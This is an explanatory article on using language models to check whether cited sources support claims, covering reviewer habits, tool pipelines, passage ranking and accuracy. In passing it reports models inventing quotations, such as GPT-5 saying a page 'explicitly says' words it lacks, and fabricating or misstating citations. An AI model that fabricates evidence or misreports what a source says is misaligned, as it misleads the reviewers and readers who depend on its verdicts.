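# Checking citations with language models, and the risk that reviewers trust the verdict without reading the source

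## What it means for a source to support a claim, and why reviewers rarely check

An author cites another document to show readers where the backing for a statement lies. That statement is the claim, and the sentence or sentences that carry the reference are the citing passage. Research papers, court filings and encyclopaedias depend on citations because no reader can redo all the work that a text builds on. When a real and respectable source does not support the claim, nobody notices until somebody reads the source.

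Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a version of that reading. In a support check, the model receives the claim and all or part of the source, and returns a verdict such as supported, partly supported or not supported. A human reviewer, such as a conference referee or the editor of a report, then receives the verdict and has to decide whether to open the source as well.

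### Three questions about one citation

A reviewer can ask whether the cited work exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether cited sources exist became a public worry when language models began to invent references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of automatic reference checkers, reports that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 53 with fabricated citations that had passed peer review. One kind of fabrication that *HALLMARK* catalogues pairs real researchers with a title none of them wrote.

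A citation to a real paper can contain errors, such as the wrong conference or another paper's list of authors. The reader can usually still find the paper, with some annoyance.

Whether a source supports a claim depends on the source's content. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that cites a source for the claim that 32% of patients drop out of care before starting HIV treatment. The cited passage gives 23%, and that figure includes early deaths as well as dropouts. Medical researchers have long distinguished such errors from mistakes in the reference list. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reserves "citation inaccuracy" for technical errors, such as a misspelled name, and uses "quotation inaccuracy" for a claim that misrepresents its source. It puts the rate of quotation inaccuracy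 at roughly one quotation in six.

Many citation-checking tools don't check whether a source supports the claim. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", but its system only compares a reference's title, authors, identifier, venue and year with scholarly records and returns "real" or "fake". The paper with the wrong dropout figure would pass. Kim and colleagues also leave claims out of their benchmark, saying that checking them requires the full text.

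Language models also cite real papers that don't support their claims. In *MagTrace* (2026), a project on tracing the magnetic order of materials through the literature, a model working from memory alone produced 122 citations to real papers with readable abstracts, and 21 of those abstracts (17%) contradicted the claim. With a single literature search, the share fell to 5%. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, reports a larger audit of 3,342 real citations from the model DeepSeek-V4, in which 41.2% supported the claim, 45.8% supported it in part, and 13.1% did not support it. The audit's figures are rough because another language model judged the citations from titles and abstracts, and a second judge put the unsupported share at 7.6%. Abstracts are also weak evidence because, according to *SemanticCite* (2025), they rarely mention the experimental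 conditions and limits on the population studied that are needed for a fair judgement.

### Degrees of support

Researchers who label citations by hand use schemes that vary in detail. Liu and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of error, while *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six labels. Both groups draw on Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), who annotated citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers for *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*. Four degrees of support cover most cases.

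| Degree | Relation between source and claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The source states everything in the claim, with the same scope and strength. | The source reports side effects in 30% of participants, and so does the claim. |
| Partial support | The source backs at least one part of the claim, and the rest goes beyond it. | The claim links high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer. The source did not examine cancer. |
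| No support | The source does not state the claim, and may not touch the subject at all. | The claim concerns organic materials in electronic devices. The source is about moths and pheromones. |
| Contradiction | The source states the opposite. | The claim is that a human protein did not appear in the gut of certain mice. The source found plenty of it in the colon. |

Every example but the first comes from a published paper in Liu and colleagues' collection. The moths appear because a fault in the system that resolves papers' permanent identifiers led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the same article.

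The degrees are not sharply separated. He and colleagues count any misreported number as a major error, whereas Baethge and Jergas treat a small error in a rate as minor, and give the example of a paper that referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Annotators also have to decide whether a source must state a claim explicitly. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the source described training data for an "intent classifier", a program that identifies what users are asking for, and the claim mentioned "user questions". The annotators accepted the claim because the source implied it, but marked the case as borderline. Three experts labelled He and colleagues' dataset, and their agreement was about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement for this sort of work, but it still means that when a model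 disagrees with the official label, the model is not always wrong.

A subtler error is to cite a description as a recommendation. Liu and colleagues quote a paper that used three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". The study it cited had surveyed 220 papers, found anywhere from 1 to 96 focus groups in each, and criticized researchers for rarely explaining the number, but it had not recommended one. The same researchers later checked 205 articles that cited their study and found this type of error in 50.7%.

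Support is also different from truth. Baethge and Jergas note that an author can quote a source correctly and still pass on something false, because the source itself is wrong. A support check doesn't test whether the source is right.

### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter does not address people who take opioids at home for months, and Jick later said the study had not followed patients after they left hospital.

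In 2017 a Canadian team led by Pamela Leung counted 608 citations of the letter. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, a review of opioid misuse, 439 of the citing authors used it as proof that addiction was rare. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 of the 608 articles, or 81%, did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Some authors went further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

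Researchers disagree about how much harm followed. Leung's team concluded that this pattern of citation had contributed to the North American opioid crisis, and the journal attached a warning note to the letter. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on clinical care. They saw its use as typical of how drug companies and others had exerted influence.

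The letter is a useful example for support checks because it passes so many easier tests. It exists, its details are simple to get right, and a hurried reader who searches it for the word "rare" finds a sentence that seems to match. How well it supports a claim depends on the claim's exact wording. If an author writes that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, the support is partial, because the letter backs that only for hospital patients. Under He and colleagues' scheme, such over-generalisation is a minor error. If the author writes instead that addiction is rare in long-term opioid therapy, the error is major, because the letter does not address that claim. Either sentence could reassure the same doctor, so the grade is a poor guide to the damage here.

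### What reviewers check and what they skip

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before publication, is the obvious place to catch citations that don't support their claims. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers catch them. They interviewed 12 reviewers for about an hour each, half from human-computer interaction (HCI) and half from AI. They then surveyed authors with papers at two large 2026 conferences, CHI for HCI and AAAI for AI, and kept 203 responses from people with reviewing experience.

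Only 4.25% of the 3,010 CHI authors and 2.84% of the 3,445 AAAI authors whom the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those who did may well care more about checking citations than those who didn't. The researchers also had to exclude authors in China, where their gift-card service did not work. All the answers are self-reported. If the results are biased, they probably overstate how much checking reviewers do.

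Even so, the interviewees described checking few citations. One said that a paper may contain a hundred citations, of which three to five matter. The interviewees looked up the ones the paper's argument depended on, such as those supporting the research problem, the competing methods, and the gap the paper was meant to fill. They skipped background and related work, especially when the argument seemed reasonable or fitted what they already knew. Several considered accuracy the author's job. One reviewer looked up references mainly to learn, and only incidentally to assess the paper.

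The survey gives a similar but more detailed picture. Reviewers rated citations to methods, comparisons, theory and other relevant work as more important than background citations, and reported checking more of them and with more effort. Few said that they verify almost all citations to work they do not know. This is a sensible way to use scarce time, but it can miss unsupported claims in the background section. A sentence such as "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" typically appears there and agrees with what the reader has heard elsewhere, so it is the sort of claim these reviewers would accept without checking.

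Asked what gets in the way, they could tick several answers from a list:

| Barrier | Reviewers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact statement in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar field | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |
| Unclear why the author chose the citation | 36.9% |

The questionnaire described the second barrier as finding a statement in a long or complex source "such as a book", so the 63.1% figure may not apply to short papers. Lack of time is unsurprising given the growth in submissions and reference lists. Between 2015 and 2026, submissions rose from 1,520 to 6,730 at CHI and from 1,994 to 23,680 at AAAI. The average CHI paper had about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

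Conferences do little to get reviewers to check citations. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six HCI and AI conferences and found none that explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Only ICLR, a machine-learning conference, encouraged reviewers to look up citations. Of the 188 survey respondents who consult guidelines, 14 recalled detailed instructions on checking citations and 95 recalled no mention of it. Reviewers who were more aware of guidelines also reported more checking, but this may be because conscientious reviewers are more likely both to read guidelines and to check citations.

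### The help reviewers ask for

Fang and colleagues offered their respondents five ways of dividing the work with an AI system, in order of rising autonomy:

1. The reviewer does all of the checking.
2. The AI only retrieves information, for instance by locating sources, and the reviewer evaluates it.
3. The AI flags possible problems, and the reviewer makes the final judgement.
4. The AI carries out a first check and writes a report, which the reviewer audits and refines.
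5. The AI does the whole check without the reviewer.

Respondents chose a level of AI autonomy for each of seven types of citation. Fewer than 10% wanted full automation. Another 44 of the 203 wanted no AI help with the task, and the researchers counted them at the first level for all seven types. Reviewers preferred less autonomy for citations to methods and theory, and for those that criticise earlier work, than for background citations, which they already tend not to check.

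The middle levels of the scale may be less safe than they sound. At the third level, the reviewer makes the final decision, but only on what the AI has flagged as possibly faulty. If the AI fails to flag a bad citation, the reviewer won't assess it unless they go looking for it. At the fourth level, the reviewer audits a report. Neither level's wording requires anyone to read the cited paper.

In an open question about the tools they would like, 35.5% of reviewers asked for help locating the exact supporting passage, nearly twice the 18.7% who asked for help judging whether the claim faithfully reflects the source. Only 5.9% asked for an interface that flags weak or mismatched citations, though this need not mean that the others object to one, since people answering an open question write down what comes to mind. The greater demand for help finding the passage fits the barriers reviewers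 reported, where finding the statement ranks just behind lack of time. It suggests that many reviewers want to find the text faster and intend to read it themselves.

### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

What reviewers want from a tool is separate from how they use it. One of the interviewees would use a language model to analyse related work but added, "I don't 100% trust it". Trust is different from reliance, which means acting on the model's output. A reviewer who sees the verdict and moves on to the next citation without opening the source is relying on the model, whatever doubts they express about AI.

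Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it. For example, a model might compare the claim about opioid patients with the 1980 letter, find matching words, and return "supported". A reviewer who would otherwise have read the letter's five sentences then skips them, and misses that the patients were in hospital. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right, as when the model flags that the claim leaves out the hospital setting and the reviewer dismisses the flag because the claim sounds like common knowledge.

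Over-reliance is defined partly by comparison with what a person would do unaided, and unaided reviewers rarely check citations. A reviewer who would never have opened a source is no worse off on that citation when the model wrongly approves it. If background citations mostly go unread today, even a mediocre tool could catch errors there that everyone now misses. The danger is greater for the few citations that reviewers do look up, the ones that support a paper's method or its claim to novelty, because a confident verdict can replace a reading that would otherwise have happened.

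Fang and colleagues' respondents hardly mention this risk. Nine of the 203 raised doubts about the reliability of AI, and three worried that researchers would lose the skill of checking. But a survey can only record how people expect to behave, and few people expect to be careless. A tool that reduces how much reviewers have to read may also lead them not to read the source at all. To find out whether it does, researchers have to show people verdicts, some of them wrong, and watch what they do.

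## How a tool pairs a claim with the text of its source

Before a model can compare a claim with its source, software has to find the citation, cut out the claim, fetch the source, clean its text and select evidence passages. The model receives only the result, so if an earlier step goes wrong, the verdict can be reasonable for the text it received and still mislead the reviewer. A researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried out most of these steps on real edits and reported on them in early 2026 in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker.

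### Finding the citation and cutting out the claim

The software lists the citations in a document and matches each one to its entry in the references. This is easy in plain text, where citation markers follow a few fixed patterns, but page layout makes it harder. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026), a tool for peer reviewers, detected 93% of the citations in ten PDF papers. On Wikipedia, some references are in a table or summary box, with no sentence attached.

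The tool then has to decide how much of the surrounding text each citation covers. Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, worked this out by hand for 509 citations, reading each cited page. About 63% covered more than half a sentence, up to a whole one. Another 9% covered half a sentence or less, and more than a quarter covered more than one sentence, sometimes skipping a sentence in between.

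Simple rules get many of these right. *AI Source Verification*, a script by the Wikipedia editor Alaexis that checks a reference when someone clicks on it, takes the text back to the previous citation or the start of the paragraph. The Wikimedia researcher takes the whole sentence. A sentence about Barack Obama that Fetahu and colleagues quote shows the difference. It has one reference for his date of birth, another for the Honolulu hospital where he was born, and another for his being the first president born in Hawaii. Going back to the previous citation divides the sentence in the right places, but the claim about the hospital no longer includes Obama's name. Taking the whole sentence keeps the name, but then the tool requires the source for his birth date to confirm the hospital as well.

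A tool can reject a sound citation when it checks the claim without its context. In March 2026, Alaexis reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that a model had labeled a claim that "she" had appeared on the game show *Countdown* "not supported" because it could not identify "she". Alaexis recommended also giving the model the article's title and the full paragraph.

Taking more text around a citation can cause a different error. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citations in chatbot answers with the pages they cited. Where a chatbot placed its markers in the running text, the study took a window of two sentences around each marker. Such a window seldom misses the claim, but it can include a statement that the citation was never meant to support.

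A language model can extract the claim instead. In *SemanticCite*, the model also rewrites it to leave out who made the finding. If a sentence credits Smith and colleagues with showing that exercise cuts cardiovascular risk by 30%, the extracted claim mentions only the exercise and the lower risk. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), an interface for examining AI answers, uses a model to split each cited sentence into minimal claims that it can test one by one. Splitting could make the verdict more precise, because the tool can show the reviewer which part of a sentence lacks support, but how well this works depends on what the parts are.

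### Splitting the Soundgarden sentence

One sentence in the Wikimedia sample describes Soundgarden as among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, which it did with A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four components:

1. Soundgarden signed with A&M Records.
2. The signing took place in 1989.
3. A&M Records is a major label.
4. Soundgarden is a grunge band, and was among the first of them to join a major label, in 1989.

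Suppose one source says only that Soundgarden signed with A&M in 1989. It supports components 1 and 2 but not 3 or 4. A second source says Soundgarden was one of the first grunge bands on a major label, thanks to its deal with A&M, but gives no year. It supports 1 and 3, does not support 2, and supports all of 4 except the date. A tool that counts fully supported components gives both sources two out of four, even though only the second supports the main point of the sentence.

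The components also overlap. Component 2 can't be true unless component 1 is, and the year appears in both 2 and 4, so one missing date lowers the score by two points. The researcher expected other people to count three to five components, and a different count would change the score.

This sentence is typical. The first fifty claims in the sample had 4.5 components on average, and some had more than ten because they listed awards or roles. If a model judged each component correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get at least one wrong in about a fifth of sentences with four or five components.

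Human editors are more relaxed about this. The researcher suspected that many would accept a source that confirmed the 1989 signing and indicated that it was unusual, and would rely on other sources to show that the band played grunge and that A&M was a major label. But a model given the four components separately may reasonably conclude that the source supports little of the sentence. The researcher later came to think that a capable model could judge the whole sentence without splitting it.

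Splitting a sentence doesn't settle which reference should support which part. Suppose the Soundgarden sentence ended with two references, a history of the band for the signing and a history of grunge for the rest. If the tool checks the whole sentence against each source separately, it returns "partly supported" twice, even though the two sources together support all of it. Pooling the sources avoids that, but the sentence can then pass even if one reference supports none of it. A model can try to match each reference to its own part of the sentence, as in RefVerifier. In another Wikimedia Phabricator thread, *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, Alaexis wrote that both rules and models generally extract claims well, but that existing tools can't handle several references supporting different parts of one claim.

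### Fetching the source

The tool next tries to retrieve the document the reference cites. To see how often this works, the Wikimedia researcher took 300 edits to English Wikipedia from December 2025 that the site's software had tagged as adding a reference.

| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged edits | 300 | |
| Text of the edit available | 292 | 8 edits that Wikipedia had since deleted |
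| Claim and web address found | 251 | 20 references with no web address, such as books; 13 edits with no new citation after all; 8 citations with no clear claim |
| Page apparently fetched | 192 | 46 requests that ended in an error, mostly because the site refused access; 13 that got no answer |

The researcher estimated that a tool could not evaluate almost half of citations. About 10% of citations have no web address or no clear claim, and about 25% of sites block automated requests. Roughly another 10% of pages seem to load but don't contain the needed text, because it is behind a paywall, in a part of the page that software has trouble reading, or one click further on. These figures add up to 45%, but the last two apply only to citations that have a web address and a clear claim. The estimate is therefore a little high, and the combined share is closer to 40%.

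The exact figure also depends on how and when the pages are requested. The researcher sent openly identified requests from a personal laptop some weeks after the edits, and results varied between attempts. Five of the 46 errors were pages that the server could not find, which would be rarer if the check ran as soon as an editor added the source, but the researcher expected more sites to block software in future. Even at half coverage, a tool could assess about 40,000 edits a month, based on the 78,460 edits that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor in December 2025.

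Other projects lose similar shares of their sources. Seo and colleagues retrieved 58.3% of 396,670 web addresses. For scholarly references, Mocan and colleagues found a free full text in 57.6% of cases, with 86% in computer science and only 35% in biomedicine. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, obtained a larger share, with full texts for 80.8% of 412 papers and abstracts for 94.9%. When the full text is missing, a tool can use the abstract, though it leaves out details. A reviewer with a subscription can also supply the source by hand, and Alaexis's script accepts pasted text.

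### How an unreadable page becomes "not supported"

A page that loads with the wrong content is harder to recognise than a refused request. Web servers attach a status code to each response, and code 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested how reliable that code is by downloading thousands of pages in October 2026. Of the pages returned with code 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. Some contained only a test to keep out bots. Others were empty frames that fill up when a browser runs the page's scripts, or a homepage in place of the requested article. A language model labelled the pages, and a reviewed sample suggested that its labels somewhat overstated this share.

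Zhang's sample included 4,795 pages cited for claims in ExpertQA, a dataset of claims that experts had checked. Only 52.1% of the pages returned HTTP code 200, which means the request succeeded, and 23.2% of those lacked the main content. A plain download therefore produced a readable source about 40% of the time.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) records a notice that software can receive in place of a page, which begins "Sorry, this webpage requires JavaScript to function correctly." If a tool gives a model this notice with the claim about Soundgarden, "not supported" is a correct verdict on the text, because the notice doesn't mention the band. But the reviewer learns nothing about the source from this verdict, which looks like any other flag on the screen.

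Zhang measured the share of cited pages that still load but no longer contain the evidence. It was 21.9% when every response with HTTP status code 200 counted as the real page, and 5.8% with the unreadable pages removed.

Models can make the same mistake when a search finds nothing. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether models could spot invented citations in legal briefs. Their test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fabricated, and GPT-5, which more often then looked elsewhere, flagged 25.0%. These checks were mostly on whether a case exists, but a check on whether a source supports a claim can go wrong in the same way.

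A tool can check for unreadable pages before passing them to the model. Zhang found that checking for simple signs, such as very short text or a redirect to the homepage, caught 86% of unusable responses and wrongly rejected about 5% of usable ones. The tool can then retry the rejected pages with a full browser, which recovers some of them but took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for a plain download.

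The tool needs a separate label for sources it could not read. A general "unverifiable" label is too vague, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. Its AI judge gave that label to 2.74% of 6,852 citations, and in 23.9% of those cases the judge's reasoning mentioned refused access. The other cases may include unclear evidence, which calls for a different response from the reviewer.

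Leaving out unreadable sources prevents false flags but makes the remaining sources less representative. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) left out 11.7% of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries of medical questions for this reason. In Seo and colleagues' collection, forums and question-and-answer sites fell from 16.6% of sources before fetching to 8.6% afterwards. A reviewer who sees only the completed checks learns only about the sources that were easiest to fetch.

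### Cleaning the text

A fetched web page is full of menus, legal notices and formatting code, and cleaning should leave only the text a reader would care about. Removing too little gives the model more to read, which costs money but rarely changes the verdict. Removing too much is worse. When the Wikimedia researcher ran a small model on 37 claims, it wrongly judged five as not fully supported. For two of these, the publication date was missing from the cleaned text, and the model made a wrong assumption about the date.

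Cutting a text short can cause similar problems. Alaexis's script kept the first 12,000 characters of each page, or around 2,000 words. That covers most news articles, but in a long report the evidence may come after the cutoff, and the model would check the claim against only the introduction.

PDFs also cause trouble because some are scans, which are pictures of text. *Attribution Gradients* had to exclude one such paper. Even when text extraction works, it can lose information that is visible on the page. *AtomCite* (2026), which checks citations to particular pages of long documents, got better results from models given page images than from any text-only method it tested.

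### Selecting evidence passages

A cleaned paper may run to dozens of pages, and having a model read all of it for every claim is slow and expensive. Most tools therefore split the source into passages and rank them by how well they match the claim. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a checker for scientific manuscripts, uses this method to reduce the model calls for a typical paper from about 2,000 to about 800.

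The classic ranking method is BM25, a formula from search engines that scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used it in an experiment on checking AI answers, to pick out three paragraphs for each answer. For each word that the passage shares with the claim, the formula computes:

weight × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

The score of the passage is the sum of these values. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length of all passages. The constant k, often 1.2, limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b, often 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages. The weight is higher for rare words. If n of the N passages contain the word, a common version is:

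weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose a tool compares the claim "Magnesium prevents migraine" with an invented source that has four passages of ten words each. The passages are equally long and no matching word occurs twice in one passage, so only the weights of the matching words affect a passage's score. "Prevents" occurs in one passage, so its weight is ln(3.33), or 1.20. "Magnesium" and "migraine" each occur in two, so each has a weight of ln(2), or 0.69.

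| Passage | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium prevents migraine attacks, according to several small earlier trials. | magnesium, prevents, migraine | 2.59 |
| Patients taking magnesium had fewer headaches than patients taking placebo. | magnesium | 0.69 |
| Migraine affects roughly one adult in seven across the world. | migraine | 0.69 |
| The benefit appeared only in people with a measured deficiency. | none | 0 |

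The top-ranked passage describes other people's trials. The passage with the source's own result gets the same score as a general statement about migraine, because BM25 does not match "headaches" with "migraine".

Embedding models help with that by turning the claim and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool then picks the passages closest to the claim. Many tools combine both methods, then have a slower model, called a reranker, read the claim together with each of the best candidates and reorder them. *SemanticCite* does this with pieces of only 512 characters, about 80 words. In a test by Mocan and colleagues on 65 citing sentences with full papers, the right passage was among the top three in 52% of cases with embeddings alone and in 69% with a reranker.

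A language model can also read the whole paper and choose the passages itself. On the same test this reached 68%, no better or worse than the reranker. Sadeghi and colleagues got better final verdicts when embeddings chose the passages than when a model did, and suggested that the model picked text that was on topic but not strong evidence. But their test had only 91 claims, and the difference in overall accuracy was about three claims. A document can also be too long for a model to take in at once, as Alaexis found with one report.

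When a model chooses the text, it may also change the wording, so that the result is no longer an evidence passage. *Attribution Gradients* had this problem, and its software could not find some of the model's excerpts in the PDF. Sadeghi and colleagues avoided it by having the model return line numbers, which the software used to copy the text.

### Qualifications outside the selected passage

In the magnesium example, the passage that matters most to a reviewer limits the benefit to people with a deficiency. It scores zero because it shares no words with the claim. If the tool keeps the top three passages, the model receives a statement that magnesium prevents migraine, a favourable result and a background fact. "Supported" is a fair verdict on those three, but the source as a whole supports the claim only for some patients.

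The tool searches the source for text that resembles the claim, so an author who leaves a qualification out of the claim also removes the words that would lead the search to it. Embeddings reduce this problem but don't solve it, because a sentence about who took part in a study may not be close in meaning to a sentence about what a drug does. The 1980 letter on opioids is short enough that the model can be given the finding and the hospital setting together, but in a long paper the result may be in the abstract and the description of the patients ten pages later.

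Larger passages are more likely to keep a finding and its limits together. Sadeghi and colleagues use passages of 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and also give the model the abstract. If the model is given the whole document, its input at least includes any limits the source states. The reviewer may still not see them if the screen shows only the two or three sentences that best match the claim.

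## How the model judges support, and how often it is wrong

Once the software has a claim and some text from the source, it puts both into a prompt, the written input to a language model. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) published the prompts they used to compare eight models. (They work at the accountancy firm PwC and are not the team that counted citations of the opioid letter.) They tell the model that it is an expert fact-checker and give it the claim, the web address and the text of the page. They ask whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear on the page, and whether anything there contradicts them. The model returns 1 if the page supports the facts and 0 if it contradicts them, leaves them out or gives no way to verify them. It also writes a short explanation.

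One of the researchers' test claims describes the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum of terms, and cites an online textbook. The textbook covers the Taylor series but defines it as an infinite sum. The researchers ask about relevance and support separately, so the right answers are 1 for relevance and 0 for support.

A model with only two possible verdicts gives the same label to a source that contradicts the claim and one that never mentions it. Sadeghi and colleagues use three verdicts: supports, contradicts, and not enough information. Mocan and colleagues add a fourth for partial support. Their software also relaxes the criteria when the citing passage uses cautious wording, such as "suggests" or "may indicate", because a cautious claim needs less support.

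Sadeghi and colleagues' template puts the verdict before the reasoning. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which reduces the problem, but the explanation the reviewer sees may still differ from whatever led to the verdict.

### Small classifiers and single facts

A small specialized model can check support, so a general model like ChatGPT isn't required. Researchers have long trained small models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MiniCheck is a family of small models trained for the similar task of deciding whether a document supports a claim. Such classifiers cost little to run, which matters for a site that receives tens of thousands of new citations a month.

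There is little evidence on how well these models work. The Wikimedia researcher built a prototype around a MiniCheck model with about 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that it did not seem effective. That impression came from early trials, and the researcher had not tried the larger version with 7 billion parameters. *Peerify* (2026) tested inference models on a related task, checking what peer reviewers say about a paper against the paper itself. It used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common one. The small models never exceeded 0.24, while the best general models reached 0.45 to 0.50 on claims that the paper alone could settle. One reason is that the small models read at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and often decided without seeing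 most of the evidence.

The small models in these results had not been trained for this exact task. In another thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, the researcher argued that small models trained on good examples still tend to match or beat general ones. Wikipedia could supply such examples, since its editors tag citations that fail verification.

Either kind of model can judge a whole sentence or one fact at a time. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks single facts. It drafts answers to legal questions, and a second copy of the same model then splits each answer into small claims and compares each claim with the passage it cites. The tool then needs a rule for combining the verdicts. At one point the researchers required the audit to approve 95% of the claims in a draft, and had the system rewrite any draft that fell short. Under that rule, 92.7% of runs still failed after the last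 permitted rewrite, and 48.1% of answers were acceptable, compared with 70.8% without the rule. The audit was too unreliable for such a strict standard, and the rewriting made the answers worse.

### Confidence and repeated sampling

Many tools ask the model how confident it is, but the answer is easy to misread. The Wikimedia researcher's trial tested gpt-oss-20b on 37 claims. When the model judged a claim unsupported, its confidence score seemed to express confidence in that verdict. A score of 90 could therefore mean that the source clearly supported the claim or that it clearly did not, depending on the verdict. The researcher suggested asking for a single score for the degree of support and deriving the verdict from that.

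A tool can also estimate confidence by running the same check several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the verdict can change between runs. The tool takes the majority verdict and reports the percentage of runs that returned it as its confidence. If four out of five runs return "supported", the confidence is 80%.

Errors in repeated runs aren't independent, because every run uses the same model and the same text. If they were independent, and each run were right 80% of the time, a majority of three runs would be right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five 94.2%. But if cleaning has removed the article's publication date, all five runs lack the date and may well make the same wrong assumption. Agreement between runs therefore shows that the model is consistent, but not that its verdict is right.

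Using different models should help, but they can also make the same mistakes. Leung and colleagues compared eight models. Two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from rival companies but gave the same answer in 93.6% of decisions. They also had the two lowest scores on factual support, which suggests that many of their errors were the same.

Disagreement between models is still useful for finding the hard cases, and a split vote is a good reason for a reviewer to open the source. To label their test data, Leung and colleagues had a panel of six models make 1,248 decisions, half on relevance and half on support. The panel was unanimous on 870, and a human settled the other 378. On the support decisions the human settled, individual models matched the human's label only 43% to 67% of the time.

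### Checking that a quotation exists

Some tools make the model quote the passage behind its verdict. Ordinary software can then check whether the source contains those exact words, ignoring differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. This check takes almost no computing time and gives the same answer every time.

Models can invent quotations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested models on legal citations in which he had changed the page number. GPT-5 accepted one such citation for the claim that courts must analyse statements in context, although the altered page number led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. It wrote that the page "explicitly says" that "we must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context", but those words are not on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation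 claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that it did not. Searching the cited page for the model's exact quotation would catch cases like the casino one.

The same test works on quotations in the citing passage. Most of Verma's wrong-page examples contained a quotation from the case. Among those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have found errors that the model missed. In real documents, the search would also reject some valid quotations, for instance where the author shortened the original or the scanned text contains errors.

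Other projects have added checks of this kind. In a test against a set of 102 articles, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared the source with every quotation that a tool reported. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) had eight models answer questions about single papers, and scored the citations with both a fixed-rule matching program and a language model. The program's scores varied substantially between models, while the language model gave them all similar scores.

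But a real quotation may not support the claim. A model could quote the 1980 letter's sentence on addiction exactly and still be wrong that it supports a claim about long-term opioid therapy. The test also can't show whether the source qualifies the quoted sentence elsewhere. And some claims have no matching passage. One of GANDR's claims was that a contract did not address who owned the intellectual property, which a reader can confirm only by reading the whole contract.

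### Accuracy on Wikipedia citations

To measure accuracy, researchers need citations already known to be sound or faulty. The two most useful figures are the detection rate (the share of faulty citations that the model flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound citations that it flags). Neither figure means much alone, because a useless model that flags every citation would still have a perfect detection rate.

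Alaexis, who wrote the Wikipedia script, reports that with Claude, the best model tested, it finds about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. These figures date from early 2026. The summary posted on Wikimedia Phabricator labels them "specificity" and "false positives", which is confusing because those two rates should add up to 100% under the usual definitions. "Specificity" there treats "supported" as the positive result, so it means the share of bad citations detected, while "false positives" means good citations wrongly flagged.

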